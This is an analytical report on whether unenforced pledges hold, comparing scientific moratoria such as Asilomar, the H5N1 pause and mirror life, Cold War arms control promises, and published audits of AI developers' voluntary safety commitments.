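In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and copy the result, known as recombinant DNA, inside bacteria. The bacterium they used commonly lives in the human gut, so some biologists worried that a harmful new strain might spread. In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974) asked scientists worldwide to join them in putting off two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself in bacteria. The eleven signatories wanted the halt to last until scientists had assessed the hazards or found ways to contain them, and asked for an international meeting early the next year.

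The letter probably prevented some experiments. Shortly before it appeared, researchers were writing to request plasmids, small rings of DNA that can carry genes into bacteria. According to Time's *Doomsday*, some wanted them for the same kind of tumour-virus experiment that the biochemist Paul Berg, the letter's lead author, had given up two years earlier. Berg recalled being "really shocked". The requests are unusually good evidence that the moratorium was binding, because they show what some scientists were planning to do without it. Such requests might also have exposed a breach, since a researcher who needs materials from a colleague may have to explain what they are for.

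The halt lasted about seven months. In February 1975, about 150 scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California, joined by lawyers and 16 journalists. The scientists decided, despite some outspoken opposition, that the research should resume under strict guidelines. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's main funder of medical research, issued those guidelines in July 1976.

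Berg (2004), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, writes that the moratorium was "universally observed". The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* uses the same phrase, so it may not be an independent judgement. Neither explains how anyone knew this. A forbidden experiment might have involved only two or three people in a laboratory that did similar permitted work every day, and many scientists had objected to the letter.

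The only well-known violation from those years was of the guidelines, after the moratorium had ended. In early 1977 a team at the University of California, San Francisco, was racing to copy the insulin gene in bacteria and used a plasmid that NIH had not yet certified. The researchers called it a misunderstanding and destroyed the material. The journal *Science* did not report the violation until that autumn.

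### The H5N1 pause

H5N1 is a bird flu virus that rarely infects people but often kills those known to have caught it. In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States, reported creating strains that spread easily between ferrets, the usual animal model for human flu. The US government asked two journals to leave out key details of the work.

On 20 January 2012, 39 researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced a voluntary 60-day pause. They agreed not to do work that might make H5N1 more transmissible in mammals, or experiment with live viruses already known to spread between ferrets. CIDRAP News' *Researchers announce pause in controversial H5N1 studies* (2012) reports that Fouchier admitted the researchers were worried that a government might stop the research. NIH, which had funded both men's studies, said that it and other US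 agencies would abide by the pause.

The signatories had promised to stop laboratory work but said nothing about delaying publication, and full versions of both papers appeared in May and June 2012, while the pause was still in force. The two teams therefore got credit for their most important results and lost only time on their next experiments, which they were impatient to start. Almost eight months into the pause, *The pause on avian H5N1 influenza virus transmission research*, a paper published in 2012, argued that researchers with their governments' approval should resume work.

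The pause ended on 23 January 2013, after just over a year. Forty of the scientists who had joined it declared that it had met its aims in some countries and nearly met them in others. *Post-Discussion, Scientists End Voluntary Avian Flu Moratorium* (Breindl, 2013) notes that they still asked colleagues not to restart in countries that had yet to settle the conditions for such work. The United States was one of those countries, and the need for US funding continued to hold back the two leading teams after the pause ended. CIDRAP News' *Research moratorium on modified H5N1 viruses ends* (2013) reports that Fouchier expected to restart within weeks the part of his work that NIH didn't fund, while Kawaoka had to wait for the US agencies.

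The biologist Richard Ebright called the decision to end the pause "premature and irresponsible", because nobody independent had weighed the risks against the benefits. He objected that the people who wanted to do the research had decided for themselves when the pause had served its purpose, not that anyone had broken it. AI companies similarly decide for themselves when to revise their safety frameworks.

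A study published in May 2013 shows how little outsiders could check. Scientists at a veterinary institute in Harbin, China, had made hybrids of H5N1 and a human flu virus, some of which spread through the air between guinea pigs. The Center for Vaccine Ethics and Policy's *H5N1 Research Moratorium* (2012) lists Hualan Chen, whose team did the work, among the signatories of the pause. According to CIDRAP News' *Study* (2013), the researchers said that they had finished all the experiments before the pause began, and that the pause had kept them from going on to ferrets. Ferrets were the obvious next step, so leaving them out is a sign that the pause changed what the team did. No evidence suggests that the researchers misstated when they ran the guinea-pig experiments, but only the institute's own records could confirm the dates.

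People sometimes confuse this pause with a later one. In October 2014 the US government stopped new funding for experiments expected to make flu and two other kinds of virus more dangerous, and it lifted the restriction in December 2017. The government also asked researchers who already had grants to stop voluntarily, but the funding restriction applied whether or not researchers agreed with it, so the later pause provides little evidence about whether scientists keep unenforced promises.

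### Human germline editing

Germline editing changes the genes of an embryo, an egg or a sperm cell, so any resulting child can pass the changes on. In December 2015 the science academies of the United States, Britain and China held a summit on it in Washington. The organising committee of twelve scientists and scholars, two of them based in China, approved of laboratory research on embryos but said nobody should use edited ones to start a pregnancy. Its main conclusion, published in the National Academies' *On Human Gene Editing* (2015), was that it would be "irresponsible to proceed" with clinical use until scientists had resolved the safety problems and there was "broad societal consensus" that it was appropriate.

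The committee told other people what would be irresponsible, but nobody outside it signed anything, so this wasn't a moratorium, if that means an agreed halt. Its chairman, David Baltimore, who had also signed the 1974 letter, said the committee had chosen not to use the words "ban" or "moratorium", according to Xconomy's *Gene Edit Summit Leaders Stop Shy Of Call To Ban Germline Changes*. The conditions were also vague. Researchers could persuade themselves that they had dealt with the safety problems, and nobody had said how to measure consensus.

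He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, edited human embryos to try to make the children resistant to HIV. Twin girls were born in the autumn of 2018, and a third child followed. Chinese health rules already forbade the procedure, so he defied his own government as well as the summit's organisers.

Several scientists abroad had known about He Jiankui's work. Matthew Porteus of Stanford University learned of the plan early in 2018 and told him it was a mistake. Stephen Quake, also at Stanford, and the Nobel laureate Craig Mello in Massachusetts both heard about the pregnancy that spring. Mello replied that he disapproved and didn't want to be kept informed, but he remained an adviser to one of He Jiankui's companies until the news broke. Stanford later found no misconduct by its researchers. None of these men had a duty to report the work, and it wasn't obvious whom they should tell.

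The public found out on 25 November 2018, when *MIT Technology Review* reported on entries it had found in a Chinese clinical trial register. The secret would not have lasted much longer, because He Jiankui wanted recognition and had already talked to the Associated Press, recorded videos announcing the births and written a scientific paper. A second international summit opened in Hong Kong two days later. Its organisers recalled in their closing statement, the National Academies' *Statement by the Organizing Committee of the Second International Summit* (2018), that their predecessors had called any clinical use irresponsible.

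In December 2019 a court in Shenzhen sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan, about $430,000, for practising medicine illegally. Two colleagues received lighter sentences. The court said the three had forged ethics documents and had acted for fame and profit. Prosecutors relied on Chinese law, and the summit's statement carried no penalty beyond the anger of other scientists.

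Earlier that year Eric Lander, Françoise Baylis, Berg and 15 others had called in *Nature* for an actual moratorium, in which governments would promise to allow no clinical use for a fixed period. Lander, Baylis and Berg had all been on the 2015 committee. In May 2025 three organisations of cell and gene therapy researchers and companies asked for a ten-year halt. But investors were already interested, and in November 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that a San Francisco start-up called Preventive had raised about $30 million to study embryo editing, with Sam Altman of OpenAI among its backers. The company said it would not try to start a pregnancy unless its research showed the method was safe. This resembles an AI developer's promise not to release a model until it has adequate safeguards, because in both cases the company does the research and judges the result.

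### Mirror life

Many of the molecules in living things can exist in left-handed and right-handed forms, and life almost always uses only one form of each. Mirror organisms would be made from the opposite forms. Nobody has built one, and most experts expect that it would take another 10 to 30 years. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that mirror bacteria might evade the immune systems of people, animals and plants, and spread without natural predators. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) reports that they recommended against allowing research aimed at creating mirror bacteria, and that they wanted funders to announce they wouldn't pay for it. They wanted work on single mirror molecules, which may make useful drugs, to continue.

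Some of the 38 gave up their own research goals. Kate Adamala had worked towards mirror cells before she changed her mind, according to Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*. Two of her co-authors wrote in Think Global Health that, as far as their team knew, all research aimed at creating mirror bacteria had stopped. After a meeting at Asilomar in February 2025, nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers signed a statement saying that nobody should create mirror life unless research convincingly showed that it wouldn't pose severe risks. In July 2026 the journalist Tom Ireland wrote in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* that he still knew of no group working on it.

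It is hard to say how much the agreement adds. Adamala and her colleagues stopped because they had become convinced of the danger, and they would presumably have stopped without signing anything. A better test is whether the agreement restrains a scientist who thinks the danger is exaggerated. *How Close Is Mirror Life Really?* (2026), from the technology newsletter SNS, identifies Ting Zhu as the only leading researcher in the field who didn't sign the warning. The newsletter is a weak source, since it names the wrong journal, and declining to sign a letter is no evidence that someone plans to build a mirror organism.

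A promise about the goal of research is also hard to check. Two laboratories might make the same mirror components, one to produce drugs and the other as a step towards a mirror cell, and their work would look the same to outsiders. Scientists disagree about how early on the path to a mirror cell restrictions should begin. Ireland's *Danger in the mirror* (2026) gives the example of a mirror ribosome, a reversed version of the machinery cells use to make proteins. It could make some drugs easier to manufacture, but it would also remove a major obstacle to mirror life. RAND's *Mirror life research trajectories* notes that there is no established way to decide which research to restrict and which only to monitor.

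Funders have gone further than the scientific bodies. As recently as 2019, the US National Science Foundation awarded $4 million to a project to build mirror cells. Since the warning, Ireland reports, several American funders have said they won't fund such work, while Britain's main public funder has only added mirror biology to its guidance on research that people might misuse. *Stopping High Risk Life Sciences Research Policy* (2026), issued by ASPR, the US health department's preparedness office, prohibits federal funding for a category of research that includes creating mirror organisms. But CITI Program, which trains researchers in ethics and compliance, points out that the policy is not a general ban on privately funded work.

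Private funding hardly matters while a mirror organism is decades away and has no clear use, but that could change. In Noema's *The Doomsday Organism*, the synthetic biologist John Glass imagines a drug company that builds mirror life and says "trust us, we'll keep this bio-contained". The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* therefore recommends screening orders for synthetic DNA and RNA, which would give suppliers a chance to notice a project its funders were willing to keep secret.

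### What a clean record can show

As with company pledges, an undetected breach of a moratorium looks the same as compliance, so a clean record is reassuring only if a breach would probably have been discovered. The chance of discovery probably differed widely among the four cases. A forbidden experiment with bacteria leaves little more than notebook entries and a few tubes in a freezer, whereas a gene-edited pregnancy involves parents, a clinic and eventually a child. He Jiankui also wanted everyone to know what he had done. The only known breach may therefore have occurred in the case where a breach was easiest to discover. The clean record on mirror life is almost no evidence of compliance yet, because nobody can build the organism.

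Still, the first two moratoria seem to have changed researchers' conduct a good deal. Researchers had been asking for plasmids for an experiment that the 1974 letter then ruled out, and Kawaoka and Fouchier waited a year to do work they openly wanted to do. This evidence doesn't depend on counting breaches, though it doesn't show that everyone complied.

### Why scientists kept their word

People who study these moratoria offer several explanations for why they held. The table shows roughly how well each explanation fits the moratoria, and how far the same condition holds for frontier AI developers.

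| Condition | Recombinant DNA | H5N1 | Germline editing | Mirror life | AI developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few people able to do the work | Yes, though more each year | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Need to publish | Yes | Yes | Yes, but it didn't deter | Yes, for now | Mostly not |
| Control by funders or journals | Strong | Strong | Weak | Growing, for public money | Weak |
| Short halt | Seven months | One year | No end date | No end date | Some pauses only |
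| Low private gain | For the forbidden experiments | Yes | No | Yes, for now | No |

Four cases are too few to show which condition matters most, especially since the conditions tend to occur together. But the details of the cases make some explanations look weaker than others.

A small community makes an agreement easier to reach, because everyone who could break it can sign, but it is less clear that a small community exposes cheating. The circle around He Jiankui was small, and its members kept quiet. Frontier AI developers are also few, but each is a company with thousands of staff and its own lawyers. An engineer who learns of a breach at a rival, perhaps from a friend, has no more obvious place to report it than Mello did.

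The need to publish explains more of why researchers complied. Academics gain little from results they can't publish, and a paper reporting a forbidden experiment in the autumn of 1974 would have revealed that its author had broken the moratorium. But a researcher could do the work in secret, wait for the moratorium to end and misstate the dates. Publication also deters only people who expect their colleagues to disapprove and who care if they do. He Jiankui seems to have expected that fame would outweigh the criticism. AI developers can sell access to a model without describing how they trained it, though releasing the model reveals what it can do, which partially substitutes for a paper.

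Control of funding best explains these cases. NIH paid for the vast majority of recombinant DNA projects in the United States and could withdraw its support, and in 2013 US agencies, rather than the other signatories, kept Kawaoka waiting. He Jiankui raised much of his own money and avoided supervision. Journals had less control than funders. At least two leading journals received his paper and neither published it, but he had already implanted the embryos. No funder has NIH's position in AI, where the money comes from investors who usually want companies to move faster. The nearest equivalent may be the firms that supply chips and rent out data centres. They could refuse service, but they profit from large training runs.

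A scientist who keeps to a short halt loses only a few months, and waiting is easier when they know it will end soon. The signatories of the H5N1 pause chose 60 days partly because, according to the NIH official Anthony Fauci, researchers were worried about an open-ended pause. Some of the pauses AI companies announced in 2026 were also brief. But a promise never to train beyond a threshold without safeguards has no end date, and a few months may matter far more to an AI company than to a virologist.

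Low private gain is a complicated explanation for why scientists observed the moratorium, because recombinant DNA was about to make people rich. In November 1974, during the moratorium, Stanford University applied for a patent on the basic technique, which Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer had developed. Both had signed the letter, and Boyer co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976. The moratorium didn't prevent any of this, because it covered neither patents nor most uses of the technique. The letter asked scientists only to weigh carefully any plan to join animal genes to bacterial DNA, which the teams racing to produce insulin would soon want to do. It forbade experiments that few people stood to make money from. When rules did restrict potentially lucrative work, in the San Francisco insulin project, a team broke them within a year of their publication, whether or not it meant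 to.

Berg doubted that the Asilomar approach would work for later disputes, and he cited economic self-interest as one reason. AI developers are promising to restrain the activity they expect to profit from, so in this respect they resemble the insulin teams more than the 1974 signatories.

The prospect that somebody else would impose worse rules also supported the early moratoria. Berg recalls that scientists at Asilomar had a stake in not leaving the rules "to be set by others", and Fouchier had the same worry in 2012. An AI company has a similar reason to keep its promises if it expects strict legislation when it misbehaves, but not if it thinks its government is more afraid of losing a race than of an accident.

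## Arms control pledges without inspection

A scientist who breaks a moratorium may lose a grant, but a government has no funder to punish it and can jail citizens who reveal a violation. Between 1972 and 1992 the United States and the Soviet Union twice made arms control promises without being able to inspect each other's compliance. The first was a treaty against biological weapons, which the Soviet Union secretly broke on an enormous scale. The second was an exchange of informal pledges to give up most short-range nuclear weapons. Both sides seem to have largely kept these pledges, although they had no legal force.

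### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in March 1975. Its members promise not to develop, make, keep or transfer biological weapons. A British draft had also banned research and provided for on-site verification. Leitenberg (2014), in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, reports that American and Soviet negotiators removed both provisions. Soviet governments had long refused to admit foreign inspectors. The United States had already renounced biological weapons, so it gave up little by accepting an unverified treaty. Inspectors would also have struggled to tell a weapons laboratory from a vaccine laboratory, since both use much of the same equipment.

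At the end of 1971, while diplomats were settling the text of the Biological Weapons Convention, the Soviet leadership approved a huge expansion of its biological weapons programme. Biopreparat, a new and nominally civilian organisation, ran the programme with the ministries of defence, agriculture and health. Leitenberg counts 40 to 50 facilities and a large testing site. The plan relied on at least seven or eight standby factories that could start mass production if leaders expected a major war. Tens of thousands of people worked in the programme. The treaty may explain why the Soviet Union wanted a civilian cover, but it did not visibly limit the programme's size.

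The first strong clue came in April 1979, when anthrax accidentally escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The US government said in 1980 that it suspected the plant, but some American scientists, including the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, later found the meat story plausible. Local pathologists had secretly kept tissue samples and notes. After the Soviet Union collapsed, Meselson led a team to the city, and in 1994 the team reported that most of the victims had been in a narrow zone downwind of the plant. For over a decade, outsiders had reason to suspect a breach but could not rule out an innocent explanation.

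Insiders provided evidence that the accident could not. In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of the main research institutes, defected to Britain. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's second-in-command, left for the United States in 1992. According to the encyclopaedia article *Soviet biological weapons program*, he confirmed that the programme had been massive and still existed.

Pasechnik defected fourteen and a half years after the treaty took effect. Many employees probably understood only their own part of the work, and those who understood more couldn't easily leave the country. A secret can evidently last a long time among thousands of people if the state controls their jobs, their travel and the newspapers.

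### What happened after the exposure

Leitenberg reports that British and American leaders and senior officials privately pressed the Soviet government to close the programme as many as 15 times between May 1990 and July 1991. Politburo documents show that the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, knew about the programme, but he repeatedly denied that it existed.

In 1992, under American pressure, Russian president Boris Yeltsin admitted that the programme had existed and had continued until that March. He promised to abolish it and dismiss the officials who had run it, but according to Leitenberg he did neither. That September, Russia agreed to give the United States and Britain access to its military biological facilities, but Russian negotiators stalled until the talks ended in 1996, and the three main military laboratories stayed closed to both countries.

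The Soviet Union faced no heavy penalty. The treaty lets a member complain to the UN Security Council, but the Soviet Union had a veto there, as Russia does now. The encyclopaedia article *Biological Weapons Convention* notes that only Russia has ever used this procedure, in 2022, to make a discredited accusation about Ukraine. Western leaders also needed Gorbachev's cooperation on German reunification and nuclear arms, which probably made them reluctant to denounce him. American and European governments later even paid to convert many of the civilian facilities to peaceful work, which was sensible because it gave foreigners access to them.

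Even a severe penalty would have come late. A government that values next year's benefits at 90% of this year's would give a penalty 14.5 years away only about a fifth of its full weight.

The U.S. State Department's *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2025) says that Russia "absorbed, not dismantled" the Soviet biological weapons programme and still violates the Biological Weapons Convention. In May 2024 the United States sanctioned three Russian government bodies and four companies over chemical and biological weapons. Leitenberg was more cautious in 2014, writing that outsiders could not know whether the closed laboratories were still doing offensive work. The public can't check the State Department's finding because some of the evidence is in classified annexes.

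### Why the United States stopped

President Nixon announced the end of the American biological weapons programme on 25 November 1969, and the military destroyed its stockpile over the next few years. The programme had just reached fruition after 25 years of work, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *Biological warfare*, so he was not abandoning weapons that had failed. The Virtual Biosecurity Center's *President Nixon’s Decision to Renounce the U.S. Offensive Biological Weapons Program* (2013) summarises a case study that attributes the decision to international, domestic, bureaucratic and personal factors. The government's stated reasons included the weapons' unpredictability. Officials also argued that nuclear weapons already deterred an attack, and that a rich country had little to gain by developing cheap weapons that poorer ones could copy.

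Nuclear weapons alone can't explain the difference, because the Soviet Union had them too. The two countries also differed in who made the decision and who could object to it. Leitenberg attributes the survival of the Soviet programme to a small group of senior scientists, a directorate of the general staff and officials of the military-industrial commission. Military officials habitually lied even to the Politburo. In the United States, the army had to ask Congress for money, and reporters and campaigning scientists were already attacking its chemical and biological work.

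Openness didn't guarantee compliance. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) kept a small stock of shellfish toxin after Nixon had ordered its destruction, a breach far smaller than the Soviet one. It stayed secret for five years, until a Senate committee made it public in 1975. Senators could then question the CIA's director in a televised hearing, which no Soviet legislator could have done.

The American record provides little evidence about whether the treaty itself was binding. The United States had stopped its programme for its own reasons more than two years before anyone signed, and the treaty may only have made it harder to start again. American restraint also didn't depend on Soviet restraint. In a 1984 report to Congress, US officials accused the Soviet Union of violating the treaty. A player in the simple repeated game would then have restarted its own programme, but the United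 States did not.

Without inspection, a country that keeps its pledge also can't easily prove it. American agencies made this worse by using a double agent to feed the Soviet Union false reports that the United States was secretly continuing its programme. The White House and the CIA learned of the operation only in early 1971, and it ended by the middle of that year. Leitenberg interviewed former Soviet officials and scientists and concluded that the deception hadn't caused the Soviet programme to expand. But Alibek later wrote that he had believed the Americans were cheating until he visited their former weapons sites in December 1991 and found no programme. People may work on a forbidden project more willingly if they think the other side has one too.

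### The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives

Tactical nuclear weapons are meant for use on or near a battlefield, and include artillery shells, mines and short-range missiles. On 27 September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would destroy all its ground-launched tactical nuclear weapons and remove those on surface ships and attack submarines. Gorbachev announced similar measures eight days later, and Yeltsin confirmed and extended them in January 1992. These statements are known as the Presidential Nuclear Initiatives. Corin's *Presidential Nuclear Initiatives* describes them as politically but not legally binding, with no inspections and no exchange of data. Either country could withdraw without telling the other.

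Both countries made deep cuts, as far as outsiders can tell. The table's figures for 1991 and 2001 are the researcher Joshua Handler's estimates, which Corin reports. The later figures come from the Arms Control Association's *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives (PNIs) on Tactical Nuclear Weapons at a Glance*.

| Tactical weapons | United States | Soviet Union, later Russia |
|---|---|---|
| 1991 | 7,165 | 15,000–21,700 |
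| 2001 | 1,670 | 3,590 |
| 2016–17 | About 500 | About 1,850 |

The uncertainty about the Soviet total in 1991 is 6,700 weapons, nearly as many as the whole American tactical arsenal, so Russia could have kept a few thousand extra without contradicting any public figure. Even the American figures conflict. Handler counted 850 warheads for the Lance missile, but US records show that the government had dismantled 1,170 by 1997.

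Outsiders could be surest about withdrawals from other countries, because the host governments had some chance of noticing if weapons were still there. Russia had brought its tactical weapons home from the other former Soviet republics by the spring of 1992, and the United States had removed all of its own from South Korea and most of them from Europe by that July. Once a warhead reached a Russian storage site, there was no host government to watch what happened to it. In 2005 the US State Department complained that Russia hadn't publicly stated how far it had got in eliminating several types, including artillery shells and mines. Also that decade, the department told the magazine Arms Control Today that it believed Russia was keeping its pledges "for the most part". Its 2023 compliance review still listed Russia's adherence as a subject for a report to the Senate.

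### Why leaders accepted pledges they could not check

Bush was in a hurry because hardliners had tried to overthrow Gorbachev in August 1991, and during the coup Washington wasn't sure who controlled the Soviet nuclear arsenal. If the Soviet Union broke up, thousands of small, portable weapons might end up in unauthorised hands. Negotiators had taken nine years to finish START, the treaty on long-range nuclear weapons that the two countries signed in July 1991. A treaty on tactical weapons would also have required inspectors to enter storage sites and count warheads. Sokov and Potter (2018), in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives, 1991-1992*, add that presidents could make these cuts without asking their legislatures.

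The United States was also giving up weapons it had come to regard as a nuisance. A study by the Joint Staff, which advises the US military's top commanders, had recommended scrapping nuclear artillery because it was expensive and prone to trouble, and more accurate conventional weapons had made it largely obsolete. The Pentagon's policy staff opposed the artillery cuts. Brent Scowcroft, Bush's national security adviser, had wanted nuclear cruise missiles off ships since the mid-1980s. A president has little need for inspectors when he would gain by scrapping a weapon even if his rival didn't do the same.

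Sceptics argue that in the initiatives both countries only announced what they would have done anyway. The Russian legislator Alexei Arbatov said in 1999 that the Russian weapons covered by the pledges would have become obsolete and been scrapped regardless. If he was right, the pledges hardly constrained Russia.

The timing suggests the pledges had some effect. Bush's cuts went further than Scowcroft or the military chiefs had recommended, and Gorbachev's list closely resembled Bush's and followed within days. The American pledge probably made the Soviet cuts faster, and perhaps deeper, by giving Gorbachev a political reason to make them. Influencing another country is different from restraining the country that made the pledge, but it matters for AI developers too, because one company's announcement may lead others to act.

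Tactical weapons have since regained some of their value, and restraint has weakened. In 2023 Vladimir Putin said that Russia had sent tactical warheads to Belarus, although Russia had earlier stressed that it kept them all on its own territory. The US Congress has backed a new nuclear cruise missile for submarines, the kind of weapon that Bush removed from the fleet. In February 2026 a senior American official called Russia's numerical lead in tactical weapons an "intolerable disadvantage", according to Arms Control Today's *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*.

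New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian long-range weapons, expired that month. Liang, Kimball and Flatoff report in *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor* that Russia promised to hold its strategic forces steady for now if the United States did the same, and that it was unclear whether the two had reached an informal understanding. Such an understanding would be a harder test of unverified pledges than the one in 1991, because neither country regards its long-range weapons as obsolete.

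### The case for norms

An explanation based only on military usefulness may leave out norms, meaning shared beliefs about what governments should not do. The Soviet Union worked hard to hide its biological programme, which suggests that its leaders expected open possession to hurt them, though they may simply have wanted to keep the United States from restarting its own programme. By the end of 2024 the convention had 186 members, and governments accused of having biological weapons deny it. Norms may also help explain why the United States never restarted its programme, even after concluding that the Soviet Union was cheating.

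Norms can also make exposure more likely. An employee who thinks a project is shameful has a reason to reveal it even without a reward, and the treaty gave Soviet defectors a clear account of what was wrong with their work.

The effect of norms is hard to separate from that of self-interest, because both predict that a country will leave alone a weapon it doesn't want. The informative cases are governments that wanted biological weapons and thought they could hide them. The Soviet Union and Iraq were two such governments, and both built the weapons, although Iraq signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 but didn't ratify it until 1991. But a government that was tempted and held back because of the treaty would have left no factory or defector for anyone to find. The known cases therefore probably make norms look weaker than they are, though they show that norms can fail when a powerful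 military organisation wants to ignore them.

### How far companies resemble states

AI developers have less power to keep secrets than the Soviet Union had. They can sue employees and withhold money from them, but they can't stop them from leaving the country, and their engineers often move to rivals. Courts can also demand a developer's records. A breach as large as Biopreparat would probably come out much sooner at a company, unless a government classified the work to hide it.

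In other ways, companies have a harder time checking on each other than governments do. Governments have spies and satellites, though even with these the United States misjudged the scale of the Soviet programme for years. A company that spied on a rival would usually be breaking the law. But a government can punish a company more easily than it can punish another nuclear power, as long as it doesn't depend too heavily on the company.

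The nuclear initiatives are a poor guide to promises about the most capable models. Bush and Gorbachev gave up weapons their armed forces increasingly saw as a burden, whereas a developer that delays a powerful model holds back its most valuable product. A promise to retire an old model would be a closer match, but the company might have retired it anyway.

Arms cuts are also slower to reverse than a pause in AI training. A country that has dismantled thousands of warheads needs years to rebuild them, so even an unverified cut gives its rival some lasting security. A developer that pauses a training run still has its chips, its staff and usually a saved copy of the unfinished model, so it can restart within days.

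## Audits of AI developers' public pledges

Outsiders can now check some of AI developers' safety pledges against what the companies publish. In the most detailed check, Wang and colleagues studied the eight commitments that companies made to the White House, starting in 2023. They scored 16 companies on the evidence each had made public by the end of 2024.

### How the White House study works

The White House text doesn't say how much a company must do to keep each promise. Wang and colleagues therefore turned each of 30 phrases from it into a yes-or-no test, which they call an indicator. A company earned a point for each test its own documents showed it had passed. The researchers didn't use leaks, news reports or outside analyses, so companies controlled their own scores by deciding what to publish.

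Two of the researchers separately scored each company on each indicator, 480 pairs in all. They agreed 76% of the time, and the whole team settled the rest. Two people awarding points at random, in the same overall proportion, would have agreed about half the time. The scores therefore depend a good deal on judgement, and OpenAI's 25 points and Anthropic's 24 are effectively a tie.

One indicator comes from the promise to protect model weights, which included "a robust insider threat detection program". It is worth one of the three points available for weight security, and one of the 30 available overall. To earn the point, a company had to run such a programme for its models or AI services. Anthropic earned it because its Responsible Scaling Policy mentions an insider risk programme as part of its security standard. It didn't have to show that the programme was robust or had ever caught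 anyone. Adobe got a zero because the researchers found no relevant evidence. Amazon got a zero because they found none specific to Nova, its main AI model, though it may well watch for insider threats across the whole company.

### The scores

The average company scored 52%, according to Wang and colleagues. OpenAI came first with 83%, and Apple came last with 13%.

| Commitment | Indicators | Average score |
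|---|---|---|
| Mark AI-generated audio and images | 4 | 92% |
| Report publicly on models | 7 | 64% |
| Research risks to society | 4 | 55% |
| Share information about risks | 4 | 53% |
| Attack their own models to find dangers | 3 | 35% |
| Work on society's greatest problems | 3 | 35% |
| Reward outsiders who find flaws | 2 | 34% |
| Protect model weights | 3 | 17% |

Eleven companies scored zero on protecting model weights. The study's text includes Palantir, a data analysis company, among them, but one of its tables gives Palantir full marks. With the higher score, ten companies would have zero and the average would be 23%.

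Every indicator counts equally, so public reporting affects the score more than twice as much as security does. A company that published nothing about protecting its model weights could still score 90%.

The seven companies that signed in July 2023 scored an average of 69.0%, and the eight that signed that September averaged 44.6%. Wang and colleagues doubt that the two extra months explain the gap, since both groups had more than 15 months to publish evidence. They suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. Individual companies' scores support this explanation. Six of the first seven companies belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for developers of the most capable models, and they had the six highest scores. The seventh, Inflection, scored 37%, below the later group's average. The type of company therefore seems to matter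 more than the date it signed, and the gap does not show that signing changed any company's conduct.

Some points were easy to get. Anthropic got all four points for marking audio and images because it made no models that produce them. Every company got a point for joining a forum on safety standards because all 16 belonged to a consortium run by a US government institute. But companies that largely don't build models could still get a zero for not describing how they protect model weights.

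The study's standard for bounties is also stricter than the one in the White House text. Companies had promised either to set up a new bounty scheme or to add AI to an existing one. Wang and colleagues scored these as two separate indicators, so five companies that passed only one scored 50% on a promise they had arguably kept. If either had been enough for full marks, the average bounty score would have been 50%, not 34%.

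### How much a zero reveals

A zero means that the researchers did not find sufficient public evidence that a company kept a promise. How suspicious that is depends on how likely a company that kept the promise would be to publish such evidence. Suppose half of all companies run a bounty scheme and half have a programme to detect disloyal staff. A bounty only works if outsiders hear about it, so perhaps 95% of companies with one publish evidence of it, compared with 20% for the staff programme. If companies without a given measure publish no evidence of it, a zero lowers the chance that a company has a bounty scheme from 50% to about 5%, but lowers the chance that it has a staff programme only from 50% to about 44%.

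The eight scores of zero for bounties are therefore much better evidence of broken promises than the zeros for model weights. The audit is least informative about the pledges that are hardest to observe, so it is of limited help in determining whether unverifiable pledges bind.

High scores can mislead too. OpenAI earned every point for attacking its own models to find dangers, but Transformer cites a Washington Post report that in 2024 OpenAI rushed its internal tests of GPT-4o into a single week. "We basically failed at the process," a whistleblower told the Post. Wang and colleagues also gave credit for a constructive step even when a company did something else that worked against it. Meta earned the point for protecting children through its partnerships with child safety groups, even though they note that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual abuse material.

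Scores of this kind can also change when a company's conduct stays the same. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that developers became less transparent about their large general-purpose models in 2025, after improving the year before. A repeat of the White House study might therefore give lower scores even if companies had kept the same promises.

Companies' own accounts of their compliance are more favorable than the audit's findings. Meta claimed to have kept its promise to share information about risks by publishing documents about its models, but Wang and colleagues counted only information that companies shared beyond what they made public. Salesforce claimed credit for a bounty scheme without specifying that it covered AI. When Transformer asked Meta why it didn't test whether its models could copy themselves, which the White House text mentions, Meta said that it tested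 for autonomous hacking abilities, which could be considered a precursor. That answer is reasonable as far as safety goes, but it implies that Meta wasn't testing for self-copying itself.

### Late frameworks and late model reports

Some pledges are easy to check because the company promised to publish something by a known date. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris. Four more companies joined later. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, gives the deadline as 10 February 2025.

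METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a running list from a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, shows frameworks from ten of the original 16 companies and two of the four later ones. IBM has only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung has a framework for AI that runs on devices. Inflection, Mistral, Zhipu, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, 01.AI and MiniMax have published nothing. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) also counts IBM and Samsung as failures, bringing the total to eight of the 20 companies.

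The timing suggests that the promise had some effect. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft all published their frameworks in the first ten days of February 2025, and they probably wouldn't have chosen those days without the deadline. They might have published something later anyway, since regulators were also interested.

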